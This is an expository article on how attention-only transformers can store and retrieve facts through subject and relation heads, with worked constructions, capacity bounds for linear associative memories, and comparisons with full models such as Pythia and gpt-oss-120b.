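# Attention-only transformers as a model of knowledge retrieval, and what they show about full architectures

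## Attention-only transformers and two kinds of recall

A transformer is the type of neural network behind almost every current language model. It takes in text and predicts what comes next. A large one will complete "The Parthenon is in" with "Greece", even though those four words don't contain the answer. The fact must be stored somewhere in the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Researchers want to know where such facts are stored, in what form, and how many fit into a network of a given size.

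Large models are hard to analyze, so some of this research studies much smaller ones. A standard transformer alternates attention layers and MLP layers. An attention-only transformer has no MLP layers and may have only one attention layer. It is simple enough that a person can write down weights by hand and prove that they give the right answer for every fact in a list. Such an explicit choice of weights is called a construction. It is far from obvious that we can learn much about a full-sized language model from a construction in such a simplified network.

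### From text to prediction

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The network then looks up each token's embedding, a vector of $d$ numbers, where $d$ is called the embedding dimension. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens and an embedding dimension of 2,880 for the larger of two open-weight models. Theorists often simplify by using one-hot embeddings, where each token has a 1 in its own coordinate and 0 everywhere else, so the vectors of different tokens are orthogonal. This requires one dimension per token, far more than a real model has.

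Each position in the text has a vector that passes up through the layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, Anthropic, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream.

Attention layers are the only place where information passes from one position to another. An attention layer consists of $H$ heads that work in parallel, and their outputs simply add up. Write $x_1, \dots, x_T$ for the vectors at the $T$ positions of a prompt. The prediction comes from the last position, and the output of one head there is

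$$W_{OV}\sum_{i=1}^{T} a_i x_i, \qquad a = \operatorname{softmax}\left(x_1^\top W_{KQ}\,x_T,\ \dots,\ x_T^\top W_{KQ}\,x_T\right).$$

The head gives every position a score, $x_i^\top W_{KQ}\,x_T$. Softmax exponentiates each score and divides by the sum of the exponentials, which gives positive weights $a_i$ that sum to 1, called the attention pattern. The head then takes the weighted average of the token vectors and multiplies it by $W_{OV}$. So the KQ matrix determines where the head attends, and the OV matrix what an attended token adds to the output.

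Softmax gives every position some weight, but that weight is close to zero when the position's score is far below the highest. With scores of 2, 0 and 0, the top position receives about 79% of the attention. Multiplying all three scores by five raises this to more than 99.9%. Constructions rely heavily on this effect. *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the KQ matrices by a large number $\beta$, so that each head in effect picks out the top-scoring token, or averages several that tie. It also adds position vectors to the tokens when computing scores, which lets a head prefer recent tokens.

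In practice, each of the two matrices is a product of two thinner ones. The key and query matrices give $W_{KQ} = W_K^\top W_Q$, and the output and value matrices give $W_{OV} = W_O^\top W_V$. All four factors have $d_h$ rows and $d$ columns, where $d_h$ is the head dimension. In gpt-oss-120b, $d_h = 64$ and $d = 2{,}880$, so each product has rank at most 64, which limits how much one head can store.

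The MLP layer comes after attention. It takes the vector $x$ at a single position and computes $V^\top\sigma(Wx)$, where $W$ and $V$ have $m$ rows each, $m$ is the width, and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) writes out the standard design in full. In this design, the MLP processes every position separately, so it cannot bring in information from elsewhere in the prompt. But it can respond to combinations. One of its $m$ units, or neurons, can be active when the vector contains both "Parthenon" and "country" and inactive when either is missing, which no linear map can do.

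At the end, the network scores every token in the vocabulary by taking the dot product of the final vector and that token's vector. Language models in everyday use often pick at random among the high-scoring tokens, but Vasudeva and colleagues take the highest-scoring one, as do Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*. This standard is lenient because the right answer only has to score higher than the other tokens, by any margin.

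### Linearity under a fixed attention pattern

Everything a head does is matrix multiplication except for the softmax. Take a model with one attention layer and no MLP, and suppose that the attention weights are known and held constant. If $e_v$ is the embedding of a candidate token $v$, its score is

$$\text{score}(v) = \sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{i=1}^{T} a_i^{h}\; e_v^\top W_{OV}^{h}\,x_i .$$

(A full model would also add the last token's own vector. The one-layer models of Nichani and colleagues and of Vasudeva and colleagues leave it out, and little is lost, because their recall prompts all end in the same marker.)

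When the attention pattern is held fixed, each token in the prompt adds its own term to the score of a possible output. Replacing "Parthenon" with "Colosseum" then changes the score of "Greece" by the same amount whatever the rest of the prompt contains. Elhage and colleagues describe this as running the model twice. The first run records the attention patterns, and the second reuses them, which makes the scores a linear function of the tokens. *A Controlled Study of Attention-Only Transformers* (Ndubuaku, Mosoyan and colleagues, 2026) proves the same result for a single layer. The value matrix, the averaging and the output matrix are each linear, so their composition is too. This result applies to vectors after normalization, a rescaling that trained transformers apply before each layer and that most constructions ignore.

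The network as a whole is still nonlinear, because the attention pattern depends on the tokens. In an ordinary run, the swap to "Colosseum" could therefore also change where a head attends. But a hard question now splits into two easier ones, where each head attends and what it adds from there. The answers to both are in the weights, though they are hard to read out. Elhage and colleagues point out that for a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the full table of what each token adds to the attention score of each other token has some 2.5 billion entries per head.

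A single head is also limited in what it can express. Elhage and colleagues note that if one head raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also raise "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because it stores where to attend separately from what to add. This matters for recall because a fact links a subject, a relation and an object. The constructions avoid the problem by assigning the subject and the relation to separate heads and adding their outputs.

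### Factual recall and contextual recall

Researchers in this area write a fact as a subject, a relation and an attribute: Parthenon, country, Greece. (Some say "attribute type" for the relation and "answer" for the attribute.) Vasudeva and colleagues illustrate their work with three landmarks and the country of each. Add the stone each one is made of, which even a waterfall has, since a layer of dolostone forms the crest of Niagara Falls, and there are six facts:

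| Subject | Country | Stone |
|---|---|---|
| Parthenon | Greece | marble |
| Colosseum | Italy | travertine |
| Niagara Falls | Canada | dolostone |

Let $S$ be the number of subjects, $R$ the number of relations, and $D$ the largest number of distinct attributes of any one relation. Here $S = 3$, $R = 2$ and $D = 3$, and a model that stores the whole table stores $SR = 6$ facts.

In factual recall, the prompt contains both the subject and the relation. In the version Nichani and colleagues study, the subject and relation tokens appear at random positions in a sequence, random noise tokens fill the other positions, and an end marker comes last. The model must then output the attribute. If "Parthenon" and "country" appear among the noise, it should output "Greece"; if "stone" replaces "country", it should output "marble". The model must therefore use its weights both to isolate the two informative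 tokens and to store all $SR$ associations. Nichani and colleagues assume that each pair of subject and relation has exactly one attribute, and that no attribute belongs to two relations. Both assumptions hold in the table, where, for example, no attribute is both a country and a stone.

In contextual recall, the prompt does not state the relation. For example, the right continuation of "Niagara Falls, Canada. Colosseum, Italy. Parthenon," is "Greece", although the word "country" never appears. If the examples are changed to "Niagara Falls, dolostone. Colosseum, travertine. Parthenon," the right continuation becomes "marble", although the subject is still the Parthenon. The model has to infer the relation from the example pairs and then do the same lookup as in factual recall.

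This is a form of in-context learning, the general ability of language models to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. It differs from many of the best-understood cases, where the prompt contains everything the model needs. For example, Elhage and colleagues found induction heads, which look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever came after it. An induction head can't help here because neither "Parthenon" nor "Greece" has occurred before. The model must retrieve the attribute from its weights, and the examples only show which attribute to retrieve.

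Huang, Nichani and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers*, study nearly the same task, which they call in-context factual recall. In their example, they pair Albert Einstein with Germany and Isaac Newton with England, then ask about Marie Curie. They keep the facts in an MLP layer and let different relations share attributes, which makes the relation harder to infer. In their toy data, Boston is both Jack's birthplace and Alice's workplace, so the token "Boston" doesn't identify the relation by itself, whereas "Canada" in the table above does.

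### The case for removing the MLP, and the objection

Elhage and colleagues gave two reasons for dropping the MLP layers. One was that attention heads had no counterpart in the image-recognition networks that earlier reverse-engineering work had studied, and studying heads in isolation allowed a cleaner treatment. The other was that they had made much less headway with MLPs, which they called "a major weakness of our work". Because of its nonlinearity, an MLP can't be multiplied out into a table the way a head can. Researchers instead have to work out what each neuron represents, and most neurons proved hard to interpret. In a note from February 2023, Chris Olah, one of the paper's authors, still named the MLP layers as the paper's biggest weakness, and cited evidence that typical neurons have no single interpretable meaning.

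The case for studying attention-only transformers is that full transformers also contain circuits made up mainly of attention heads, and these work through the same residual stream with or without MLPs around them. Elhage and colleagues found induction heads in two-layer attention-only models and reported that large models form many of them, built in the same basic way. This finding gives the approach some support. However, induction heads copy from the prompt, so the finding does not settle much about how models recall stored facts, where the MLP is a far more serious candidate.

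One objection to attention-only models is that they leave out two thirds of the parameters in a standard transformer block. Nichani and colleagues count $4Hdd_h$ parameters in an attention layer and $2md$ in an MLP. In a standard block, the heads together span the embedding dimension ($Hd_h = d$) and the MLP is four times as wide ($m = 4d$), so attention has $4d^2$ parameters and the MLP has $8d^2$. *PocketLLM* (2025), a paper on model compression, gives the same two figures. It puts the MLP at $12d^2$ in designs like Llama's that use an extra matrix, which would raise the MLP's share to three quarters. When Ndubuaku and colleagues deleted the MLPs from a 20-layer network, its parameter count fell from 87 million to 24 million.

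The MLP layers' share of parameters can look even larger in recent large models. In gpt-oss-120b, the MLP layers hold 114.71 billion of the 116.83 billion parameters, and attention holds 0.96 billion. That comparison is a bit unfair, because only four of the 128 parallel MLPs in each layer run on any given token. The MLPs that do run still use about 3.6 billion parameters per token, nearly four times as many as attention.

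Elhage and colleagues conceded this point and added that, because many heads interact with MLP layers, the share of a model that one can understand without MLPs is even smaller than a third. The concern is greater for fact retrieval, because much of the evidence from pretrained models suggests that facts are stored in the MLPs, so removing them to study recall may remove what one wanted to study.

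It is probably best to treat the attention-only transformer as a control rather than as a miniature language model. If attention alone can store and retrieve facts, then good recall in a full model is not by itself evidence that the MLP stored them. One would have to look for what the MLP adds. It might provide more storage capacity or handle cases that sums of head outputs get wrong, or it might merely be where training tends to put facts.

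### Existence, training and use

"Attention can do factual recall" might mean that weights exist that solve the task, that training finds such weights, or that large language models recall facts this way. These claims are easy to confuse, but each needs different evidence.

In their main theorems, Nichani and colleagues prove by construction that if the network is large enough relative to the number of facts, there are weights with which it answers every prompt correctly. These proofs do not involve training, which the paper analyses separately for a simplified model with a single head and no softmax.

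Training may not find weights that solve a task, even when such weights exist. *Mind The Gap* (2025) discusses networks whose weights a compiler can write directly from an algorithm, which guarantees that a good solution exists, and reports that ordinary training fails to find such solutions even for relatively simple problems. *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs* (2026) identifies one way this can happen. It analyses a small transformer that has to recognise strings from a simple formal language, and finds that the attention weights receive no training signal about the symbol that matters until the output layer has become informative.

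Even when a transformer can implement a mechanism and small models learn it in training, it may still be an open question whether large models use it. A dispute about a different task, learning from examples in the prompt, illustrates this. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) gave hand-written weights with which a single attention layer, without the softmax, carries out one step of gradient descent on those examples. In its experiments, attention-only transformers learned weights that matched the construction, and the paper hypothesized that language models learn from examples by a similar mechanism. *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2023) compared the construction with LLaMA-7B, a pretrained language model with seven billion parameters. The construction needs most weights to be zero, and LLaMA's weights were much less sparse than that.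 Pretrained models also kept and improved their ability to learn from examples while their weights continued to change substantially, which would be surprising if the ability depended on one very specific setting of the weights. A large model might still do something equivalent with less sparse weights, but even a close match between a construction and a small trained network is weak evidence about a large one.

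## How a subject head and a relation head retrieve a fact

A single attention layer can recall a fact if one head looks up the subject, another looks up the relation, and their outputs add up. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, described this pattern in Pythia-2.8b, a pretrained language model with 2.8 billion parameters. One of their prompts was "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". Some heads, which they called subject heads, read mainly the landmark's name and raised the scores of tokens connected with it, such as "Italy" and "Rome". Others, the relation heads, read mainly the words about the country and raised "Italy", "Spain" and many other countries. "Italy" got a contribution from both. (MLP layers helped too, by raising countries in general.)

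Vasudeva and colleagues write down weights that do this exactly in a network that consists of a single attention layer, and prove that the right attribute always gets the highest score.

Each of their prompts is a series of short records about one subject. A record starts with the subject, has a fixed number of slots, and ends with a separator, after which comes the attribute. One slot, at a random place, holds a relation token, and filler words occupy the others. With three slots per record and a semicolon as the separator, a prompt might be

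*Parthenon the stone of ; marble Parthenon country in a ;*

and the right next token is "Greece". The model has to use the relation in the last record, "country", and ignore the earlier one, "stone".

### The relation head

Write $e_v$ for the one-hot vector of token $v$. Positions have one-hot vectors too, in coordinates of their own. Let $q_k$ be the vector for the position $k$ steps back from the end, and $n$ the number of slots in a record. The relation head's KQ matrix is

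$$W_{KQ}^{\text{rel}} = \beta\Big(\sum_{r} e_r + \sum_{k=0}^{n+1} q_k\Big)\,e_{\text{sep}}^\top .$$

The factor $e_{\text{sep}}^\top$ on the right makes the head selective only when the last token is a separator, which is when the model has to give an attribute. After any other token, all its scores are zero and it spreads its attention evenly. The bracket adds $\beta$ to a token's score if the token is a relation and another $\beta$ if it is among the last $n+2$ tokens. The current record is $n+2$ tokens long, so only its relation token gets both.

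The subject head's KQ matrix is simpler, $\beta\big(\sum_s e_s\big)e_{\text{sep}}^\top$. It needs no position vectors because the whole prompt is about one subject. In the example, the two heads give these attention scores:

| Token | Relation head | Subject head |
|---|---|---|
| country | $2\beta$ | 0 |
| Parthenon (second) | $\beta$ | $\beta$ |
| stone | $\beta$ | 0 |
| in, a, final separator | $\beta$ | 0 |
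| Parthenon (first) | 0 | $\beta$ |
| the, of, first separator, marble | 0 | 0 |

With the scale factor $\beta$ at 1, "country" gets only 28% of the relation head's attention, and the rest goes to ten irrelevant tokens. With $\beta = 10$, "country" gets 99.98%, and its share approaches 100% as $\beta$ grows without limit.

The OV matrix then turns the relation into a list of its attributes. Let $A_r$ be the set of attributes of relation $r$. The matrix is

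$$W_{OV}^{\text{rel}} = \sum_r \Big(\sum_{a\in A_r} e_a\Big) e_r^\top .$$

Each term $e_a e_r^\top$ is a matrix that turns $e_r$ into $e_a$ and every other one-hot vector into zero. So whichever landmark the prompt names, when the head reads "country" it outputs the sum of the vectors for "Greece", "Italy" and "Canada", which adds 1 to the score of each.

### The subject head and the sum

The subject head finds two copies of "Parthenon" with equal scores and averages them, which gives the vector for "Parthenon" again. Its OV matrix then lowers every attribute that the Parthenon does not have. With $A_s$ for the set of attributes of subject $s$, the matrix is

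$$W_{OV}^{\text{subj}} = -\sum_s \Big(\sum_{a\notin A_s} e_a\Big) e_s^\top .$$

The model adds the two outputs:

| Attribute | Relation head | Subject head | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | 1 | 0 | **1** |
| Italy | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Canada | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| marble | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| travertine | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| dolostone | 0 | −1 | −1 |

"Greece" scores highest because it is the only attribute that the relation head raises and the subject head leaves unchanged. Wrong countries and the Parthenon's other attribute score 0, and everything else scores −1. If the last record contained "stone" instead of "country", the subject head's column would stay the same, but the relation head's three points would move to the stones and "marble" would score highest.

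### What the third head is for

The full construction has a third head, which Vasudeva and colleagues call the grammar head. They pretrain their models to predict every token, but the subject and relation heads are useful only after a separator, so the grammar head handles the other positions. After an attribute it predicts the subject again, and after the subject it predicts a filler word or a relation token.

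It also has to predict a separator when a record is full. After a filler word, it attends to separators and relation tokens within the last $n+2$ tokens. While slots remain, the previous separator is still in the window, and the head predicts more filler, or possibly the relation token if none has appeared yet. At the last slot, the previous separator drops out of the window. The head then attends only to the relation token, which makes a new separator the top prediction.

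When the model has to recall an attribute, the third head is only a source of background noise. Its KQ matrix has no entry for a separator as the last token, so it averages the entire prompt. In the example, this adds 5/11 to the score of each filler word, smaller amounts to relation tokens, the separator and "Parthenon", and nothing to any attribute. (The paper's formula gives 3/11 for the filler words, apparently because it counts either the subject tokens or the separators but not both. The right answer wins in either case.)

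The noise puts a lower limit on $\beta$. "Greece" ranks first among the attributes for any positive $\beta$, because "country" always gets more of the relation head's attention than "stone" does. For "Greece" to rank above the filler words too, "country" must get more than 5/11 of that attention, which happens once $\beta$ exceeds about 1.6. The same calculation gives about 1.7 for prompts of 64 tokens, the length used in the paper's experiments with this type of model. The proof takes $\beta$ to infinity, but the mechanism doesn't require such an extreme value.

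### When two subjects share an attribute

The subject head's matrix above differs slightly from the one Vasudeva and colleagues give. In both the main text and the appendix, they define it as a sum over the other subjects, so for the Parthenon, the head subtracts each attribute of every other landmark. They then state the head's output as minus all distinct attributes that the subject lacks. The definition and the stated output agree for the three landmarks in the table, because no two share a country or a stone.

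They differ as soon as two subjects share an attribute. If we add the Erechtheion, another marble temple on the Acropolis, the printed matrix, taken literally, subtracts 1 from "Greece" when the prompt is about the Parthenon, because Greece is also an attribute of another subject. "Greece" falls to 0, level with "Italy" and "Canada", and the filler words score higher than all three.

The problem gets worse when more subjects share a value. The experiments use 256 subjects and mostly 32 values per relation, so on average eight subjects share each value. The right answer would then score around −6, and a rarer wrong answer could score higher than that. The problem almost certainly comes from a slip of notation, since the rest of the proof and the paper's comparisons with trained models use the stated output. If the sum is taken over attributes the subject lacks, as above, two subjects can share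 a country without harming recall.

The third head has a related problem that this correction doesn't fix. It maps "marble" back to the subject using a table from attributes to subjects, so if both temples are marble, it gives them equal scores. The claim that the model predicts every token correctly therefore holds only if each attribute identifies a single subject, a condition the claim about recall doesn't require.

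### Raising the right attributes instead

Nichani and colleagues had earlier given a construction in which the subject heads raise the subject's own attributes and leave all others alone. With one-hot embeddings, their OV matrices amount to

$$\sum_s \Big(\sum_{a\in A_s} e_a\Big) e_s^\top \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_r \Big(\sum_{a\in A_r} e_a\Big) e_r^\top .$$

For the Parthenon and "country", the relation part still adds 1 to "Greece", "Italy" and "Canada", and the subject part now adds 1 to "Greece" and "marble". "Greece" therefore scores 2, "Italy", "Canada" and "marble" score 1, and the other two stones score 0. Nichani and colleagues draw this as two columns of zeros and ones whose sum has a single 2, in the row where the two sets of attributes overlap.

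These totals are the earlier ones plus 1. That holds in general, because lowering what the subject lacks is the same as raising what it has and then subtracting 1 from every attribute:

$$-\sum_{a\notin A_s} e_a \;=\; \sum_{a\in A_s} e_a \;-\; \sum_{a} e_a .$$

The last sum is the same for every subject, so it can't affect which attribute scores highest, and it doesn't affect the margins between attributes either. If the model sampled from the six attributes using the softmax of their scores, it would output "Greece" 42% of the time in both versions. Multiplying the OV matrices by ten would raise this to more than 99.9%. The heads' outputs do differ between the two versions, however, and Vasudeva and colleagues report that a trained model can learn something like either one, depending on the random seed.

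The construction of Nichani and colleagues is also more general in that it divides the subjects and relations among many heads. It does this because the embeddings are random vectors that overlap slightly, so one head can distinguish only a limited number of them. Most heads are therefore not needed for a given prompt. Suppose one head handles the Parthenon and the Colosseum, and another handles Niagara Falls. If the prompt mentions the Parthenon, the second head must not affect the output, but its softmax attention weights still have to sum to one, so it must attend to some token.

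The end marker absorbs the attention of a head when none of the tokens assigned to it are present. In each head, the assigned tokens score about $\beta$, the end marker scores about $\beta/2$, and everything else scores close to zero. The first head therefore attends to "Parthenon", while the second has no token scoring above $\beta/2$ and attends to the end marker. The OV matrices map the end marker to zero, so the second head adds nothing.

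Because the random embeddings overlap, the scores are no longer whole numbers. Nichani and colleagues prove that, if the dimensions are large enough, each active head's contribution is within 1/5 of its value without overlap, with high probability over the draw of the embeddings. The right attribute then scores at least 4/5 + 4/5 = 8/5. Any other token lacks at least one of the two contributions and scores at most 6/5 + 1/5 = 7/5. (The preprint has this second inequality backwards.) The right attribute therefore still scores highest, by at least 1/5 instead of 1.

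### Where the fact is

Neither head alone stores the fact that the Parthenon's country is Greece. The relation head's output is the same for every subject, so "Greece", "Italy" and "Canada" would tie without the subject head. The subject head connects the Parthenon with both Greece and marble, but its weights don't distinguish the country from the stone, so it would leave those two tied. Adding the two outputs favors "Greece" because it is both a country and connected with the Parthenon.

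The subject head stores more than the relation head, though. With 256 subjects, eight relations and 32 values per relation, the subject head has to encode 2,048 pairs of a subject and an attribute, while the relation head only has to sort 256 attributes into eight types. One could make the model place the Parthenon in Italy by changing only the subject head, because the relation head already classifies Italy as a country. Arguably, the subject head stores what is particular to each landmark and the relation head stores a classification of attributes.

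Separate heads are not necessary either. A single head could give equal attention to the current subject and the current relation, and its OV matrix could be the sum of the two OV matrices above. Its output would be half the previous total, so the same answer would still have the highest score. Retrieval depends on the subject and the relation each making their own contribution to the score.

Pythia has something like this combined head. Chughtai and colleagues sorted heads by how much each part of the prompt contributed to their push towards the right answer. For a given relation, they called a head a subject head if the subject's words contributed on average more than ten times as much as the relation's words, and a relation head if the reverse was true. They called the many heads in between mixed heads.

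They also found that subject heads in Pythia add attributes irrelevant to the prompt. On "Michael Jordan is from the country of", a subject head still raised "basketball" significantly. The construction's subject head likewise treats "marble" and "Greece" alike, whichever is the correct answer. But the two models are similar only in how they read facts out. Pythia's subject heads read a vector that earlier layers, probably including MLPs, have already filled with information about the subject, whereas the construction's subject head reads the bare token.

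### What the proofs assume

Both proofs rely on simplifications, and some matter much more than others.

- Every name is a single token. A real tokenizer may split "Parthenon" into pieces, and "Niagara Falls" is two words to begin with. A head that looks up "Falls" alone can't tell which waterfall is meant. Something would have to combine the pieces into one vector first, and a single attention layer has no earlier layer to do that.

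- The prompt names the relation with one dedicated token. The relation head has an entry for "country" and would not recognise "is located in" as a request for the same thing. In their main experiments, with a two-layer transformer, Vasudeva and colleagues drop this assumption and let only the statistics of the filler words indicate the relation. The proof does not cover that case.

- Each subject has one attribute per relation, and no attribute belongs to two relations. Vasudeva and colleagues leave the second condition implicit, but they count the vocabulary by adding up the values of all relations, which is only correct if none appears twice. Without this condition, two of a subject's attributes can both be on the relation head's list, and they tie.

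- The output leaves out the last token's own vector. In the example, keeping it would add 1 to the separator's score and lift it to 13/11, just above "Greece". Doubling the OV matrices of the subject and relation heads puts "Greece" back in front, so this assumption is mostly for convenience.

- There are no normalization layers. In a one-layer model with one-hot embeddings this costs little. The token vectors all have the same length, so normalization would rescale them all by the same factor, and rescaling the final output does not change which score is highest. In a deeper network the vectors differ in length, and the heads' contributions would no longer have fixed sizes.

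- In the version of Vasudeva and colleagues, the embeddings are one-hot. This is what makes the scores exact, and it is also the least realistic part of the construction. For gpt-oss-120b, it would take about seventy times as many dimensions as the model has.

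## How many facts attention weights can store

Without one-hot embeddings, token vectors overlap, so a head that looks up one token also picks up a little of all the others. The number of facts a head can store depends on how much of this interference it can tolerate.

### The linear associative memory

The OV matrices in the constructions above are sums of outer products such as $e_a e_r^\top$, each of which links one input token to one output token. A matrix used this way is called a linear associative memory. In the simplest case there are $N$ inputs, and each input $x$ has one correct output $f(x)$. Write $e_x$ for the vector of an input and $u_y$ for the vector of an output. The matrix, and the score it gives to output $y$ on input $x$, are

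$$W = \sum_{z} u_{f(z)}\, e_z^\top, \qquad u_y^\top W e_x = \sum_{z} (u_y\cdot u_{f(z)})\,(e_z\cdot e_x).$$

With one-hot vectors, every term of the score is zero except the one for $z = x$, which is nonzero only for the correct output. Recall is perfect, but only $d$ mutually orthogonal vectors fit into $d$ dimensions, so $N$ can't exceed $d$, and at most $d$ of the matrix's $d^2$ entries are nonzero.

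Nichani and colleagues instead draw the vectors at random from the unit sphere. Two random unit vectors have a dot product of around $\pm 1/\sqrt d$. The correct output still gets about 1 from its own term. Most of the other terms are products of two small overlaps, so each is about $1/d$ in size, and because their signs are random, $N$ of them add up to only about $\sqrt N/d$. This noise stays below 1 until $N$ gets close to $d^2$. For example, with $d = 1{,}000$ and $N = 10{,}000$, the typical noise is 0.1. The highest of the 9,999 wrong outputs will score about 0.4, well below 1, even though there are ten times as many associations as dimensions.

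The step from 0.1 to 0.4 is where a logarithm comes in. The correct output has to beat the highest wrong one, and the largest of $N$ random values is about $\sqrt{2\ln N}$ times the typical size. Setting $\sqrt{2\ln N}\cdot\sqrt N/d$ equal to 1 gives

$$d^2 = 2N\ln N .$$

*Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (Barnfield, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proves that this is the exact limit for large random memories. Some matrix almost certainly recalls all $N$ associations if $d^2$ is above the limit by any fixed percentage, and almost certainly no matrix does if $d^2$ is below it by any fixed percentage.

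The plain sum of outer products needs $8N\ln N$, four times as much. The correct output's own score is noisy too, and in the worst of the $N$ cases the noise lowers it by about as much as it raises the strongest competitor. The gap of 1 must therefore cover twice the noise, which quadruples the required $d^2$. The original proof by Nichani and colleagues needed the fourth power of the logarithm. *Factual recall in linear associative memories* (Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard, 2026) describes how the best matrices avoid this fourfold increase by holding nearly all the correct scores just above the level of the highest competitor, rather than letting them spread widely. Barnfield and colleagues get the same capacity by reserving a small block of coordinates to repair the few associations that the plain sum gets wrong.

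For $d = 1{,}000$, these formulas give 1,000 associations with one-hot vectors, about 13,000 with the plain sum and about 46,000 with the best matrix. The last number is probably too low. Giorlandino and colleagues found that trained memories of moderate size store more than the formula predicts, and a correction conjectured by Barnfield and colleagues would raise it to about 67,000. The logarithm also applies only when the right answer must rank first. If it only has to be in the top 1% of the candidates for nearly all inputs, the theory of Barnfield and colleagues allows about 123,000.

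The OV matrix of a real head has rank at most $d_h$, which further limits how much it can store, but capacity falls more slowly than rank. Giorlandino and colleagues find that $N\ln N/d^2$ can reach 0.50 for a matrix of full rank, 0.46 for rank $d/2$ and 0.31 for rank $d/4$. They prove that these values are achievable, but the proof that nothing higher is possible covers low rank only in a simplified version of the problem. By their formula, a single head of gpt-oss-120b, with rank 64 in 2,880 dimensions, could hold about 32,000 associations between random vectors.

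### When several inputs share an output

All of these numbers assume that no two inputs have the same output. Facts don't work like that, since many landmarks are in Greece.

Suppose $k$ landmarks are in Greece, and the prompt is about one that isn't. Each of the $k$ stored terms has $u_{\text{Greece}}$ as its output vector, so the first overlap in the product is 1 instead of $1/\sqrt d$. The second overlap is still about $1/\sqrt d$, so the $k$ terms together add noise of about $\sqrt{k/d}$ to the score of "Greece". If 10,000 landmarks are spread evenly over ten countries, $k = 1{,}000$, and with $d = 1{,}000$ the noise is as large as the signal.

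A better matrix doesn't help much. With only $M$ possible outputs, the scores depend on $W$ only through the $M$ vectors $W^\top u_y$, which have $Md$ entries in total. For ten countries and $d = 1{,}000$, that is 10,000 numbers, although the matrix has a million entries. This is why Nichani and colleagues assume one-to-one associations in their first theorem and warn that the capacity may otherwise fall to about $d$.

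### From one matrix to an attention layer

Factual recall breaks the one-to-one rule in both directions, because a subject or relation can have many attributes and many subjects can share one. Theorem 3 of Nichani and colleagues handles this by requiring more dimensions. It states that an attention layer without an MLP can recall all $SR$ facts if, up to constants and logarithms,

$$d \ge \max(R, D) \qquad\text{and}\qquad H d_h \ge S + R .$$

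The first condition is that $d$ has to be larger than both $D$ and $R$, because a head outputs many attributes at once. A subject head outputs the sum of $R$ attribute vectors, and a relation head outputs the sum of up to $D$. An unrelated attribute overlaps with a sum of $D$ random vectors by about $\sqrt{D/d}$, which is small only if $d$ is larger than $D$. The same argument applies to $R$.

The second condition comes from the number of tokens a head can distinguish. A head projects each token vector into $d_h$ dimensions, where the overlaps between vectors grow to about $1/\sqrt{d_h}$. In the proof, a head can therefore handle about $d_h$ tokens, and each of the $S + R$ subjects and relations must be handled by at least one head.

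What this costs per fact depends heavily on the shape of the table. Here are two tables with 100,000 facts each, again without constants and logarithms:

| | Many relations | Few relations |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects $S$ | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Relations $R$ | 100 | 10 |
| Attributes per relation $D$ | 100 | 1,000 |
| Required $d$ | 100 | 1,000 |
| Required $Hd_h$ | 1,100 | 10,010 |
| Parameters $Hd_hd$ | 110,000 | 10,010,000 |
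| Parameters per fact | 1.1 | 100 |

(Counting all four matrices of each head would multiply the last two rows by four.)

In the first table, the layer needs about one parameter per fact, which is what people usually mean by saying that attention stores facts efficiently. Nichani and colleagues make the claim only for $R \ge D$. In the second table, the relation heads must output 1,000 attributes at once, which forces $d$ up to 1,000. The subject heads output only ten attributes each, but they share the same embedding dimension, so they need more parameters too. Real knowledge is arguably closer to the second table. A database of people might have a few dozen relations, such as birthplace and employer, with thousands of possible values for each.

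The factor of 100 comes from this construction, and nobody has proved that attention requires it. The proof suggests that it is avoidable, because its noise estimate covers the case where all subjects in a head share the same attribute. In the second table, if the attributes are spread evenly, only about one subject in 1,000 has any given attribute. Under that assumption, the same estimate shows that each head can handle about 100 times as many subjects, which reduces the parameters needed to around one per fact. Embeddings fitted to the facts, like those that Ravfogel and colleagues study, could also reduce the number of dimensions needed.

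The logarithms are a more serious problem in applying the theorem to an actual network. The formal version multiplies both requirements by the sixth power of a logarithm. For the first table, with a vocabulary of about 12,000 tokens and a 1% chance of failure, that factor is about 280 million. As stated, the theorem doesn't cover any network that anyone would build. The true factor is probably far smaller, as it turned out to be for the single matrix, but this is still a guess for the full attention layer.

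Nichani and colleagues found some experimental support by training one-layer transformers of many shapes and searching for the largest fact table each could learn with at least 99% accuracy. The number of facts grew in proportion to the number of parameters, including when every subject had a different answer for each relation and when subjects far outnumbered relations. But these networks could divide the facts between attention and an MLP, so the result is weaker evidence about attention alone.

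### The least that any model needs

A lower limit on storage follows from counting. If each attribute is a random choice out of $D$, then recording it takes $\log_2 D$ bits, whatever the architecture. Nichani and colleagues prove a slightly stronger bound. A model that makes no errors must have at least

$$SR\log_2 D + (1-c)\,RD\log_2(|\mathcal V|/D)$$

bits, where $|\mathcal V|$ is the size of the vocabulary and $c$ is a constant between 0 and 1. The second term is the cost of recording which tokens are attributes of which relation. The full bound requires a vocabulary of at least $2RD$ tokens and many more subjects than attributes per relation, but the first term holds without these conditions.

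The first term is about 660,000 bits for the first table and 1,000,000 bits for the second, or roughly 42,000 and 62,000 parameters at 16 bits per parameter. The construction uses 110,000 parameters for the first table, which is within a factor of three of the minimum, ignoring the logarithms. For the second table, it uses about 160 times the minimum. The bound applies to every kind of model, so we can't use it to determine whether attention is worse than an MLP at storing facts.

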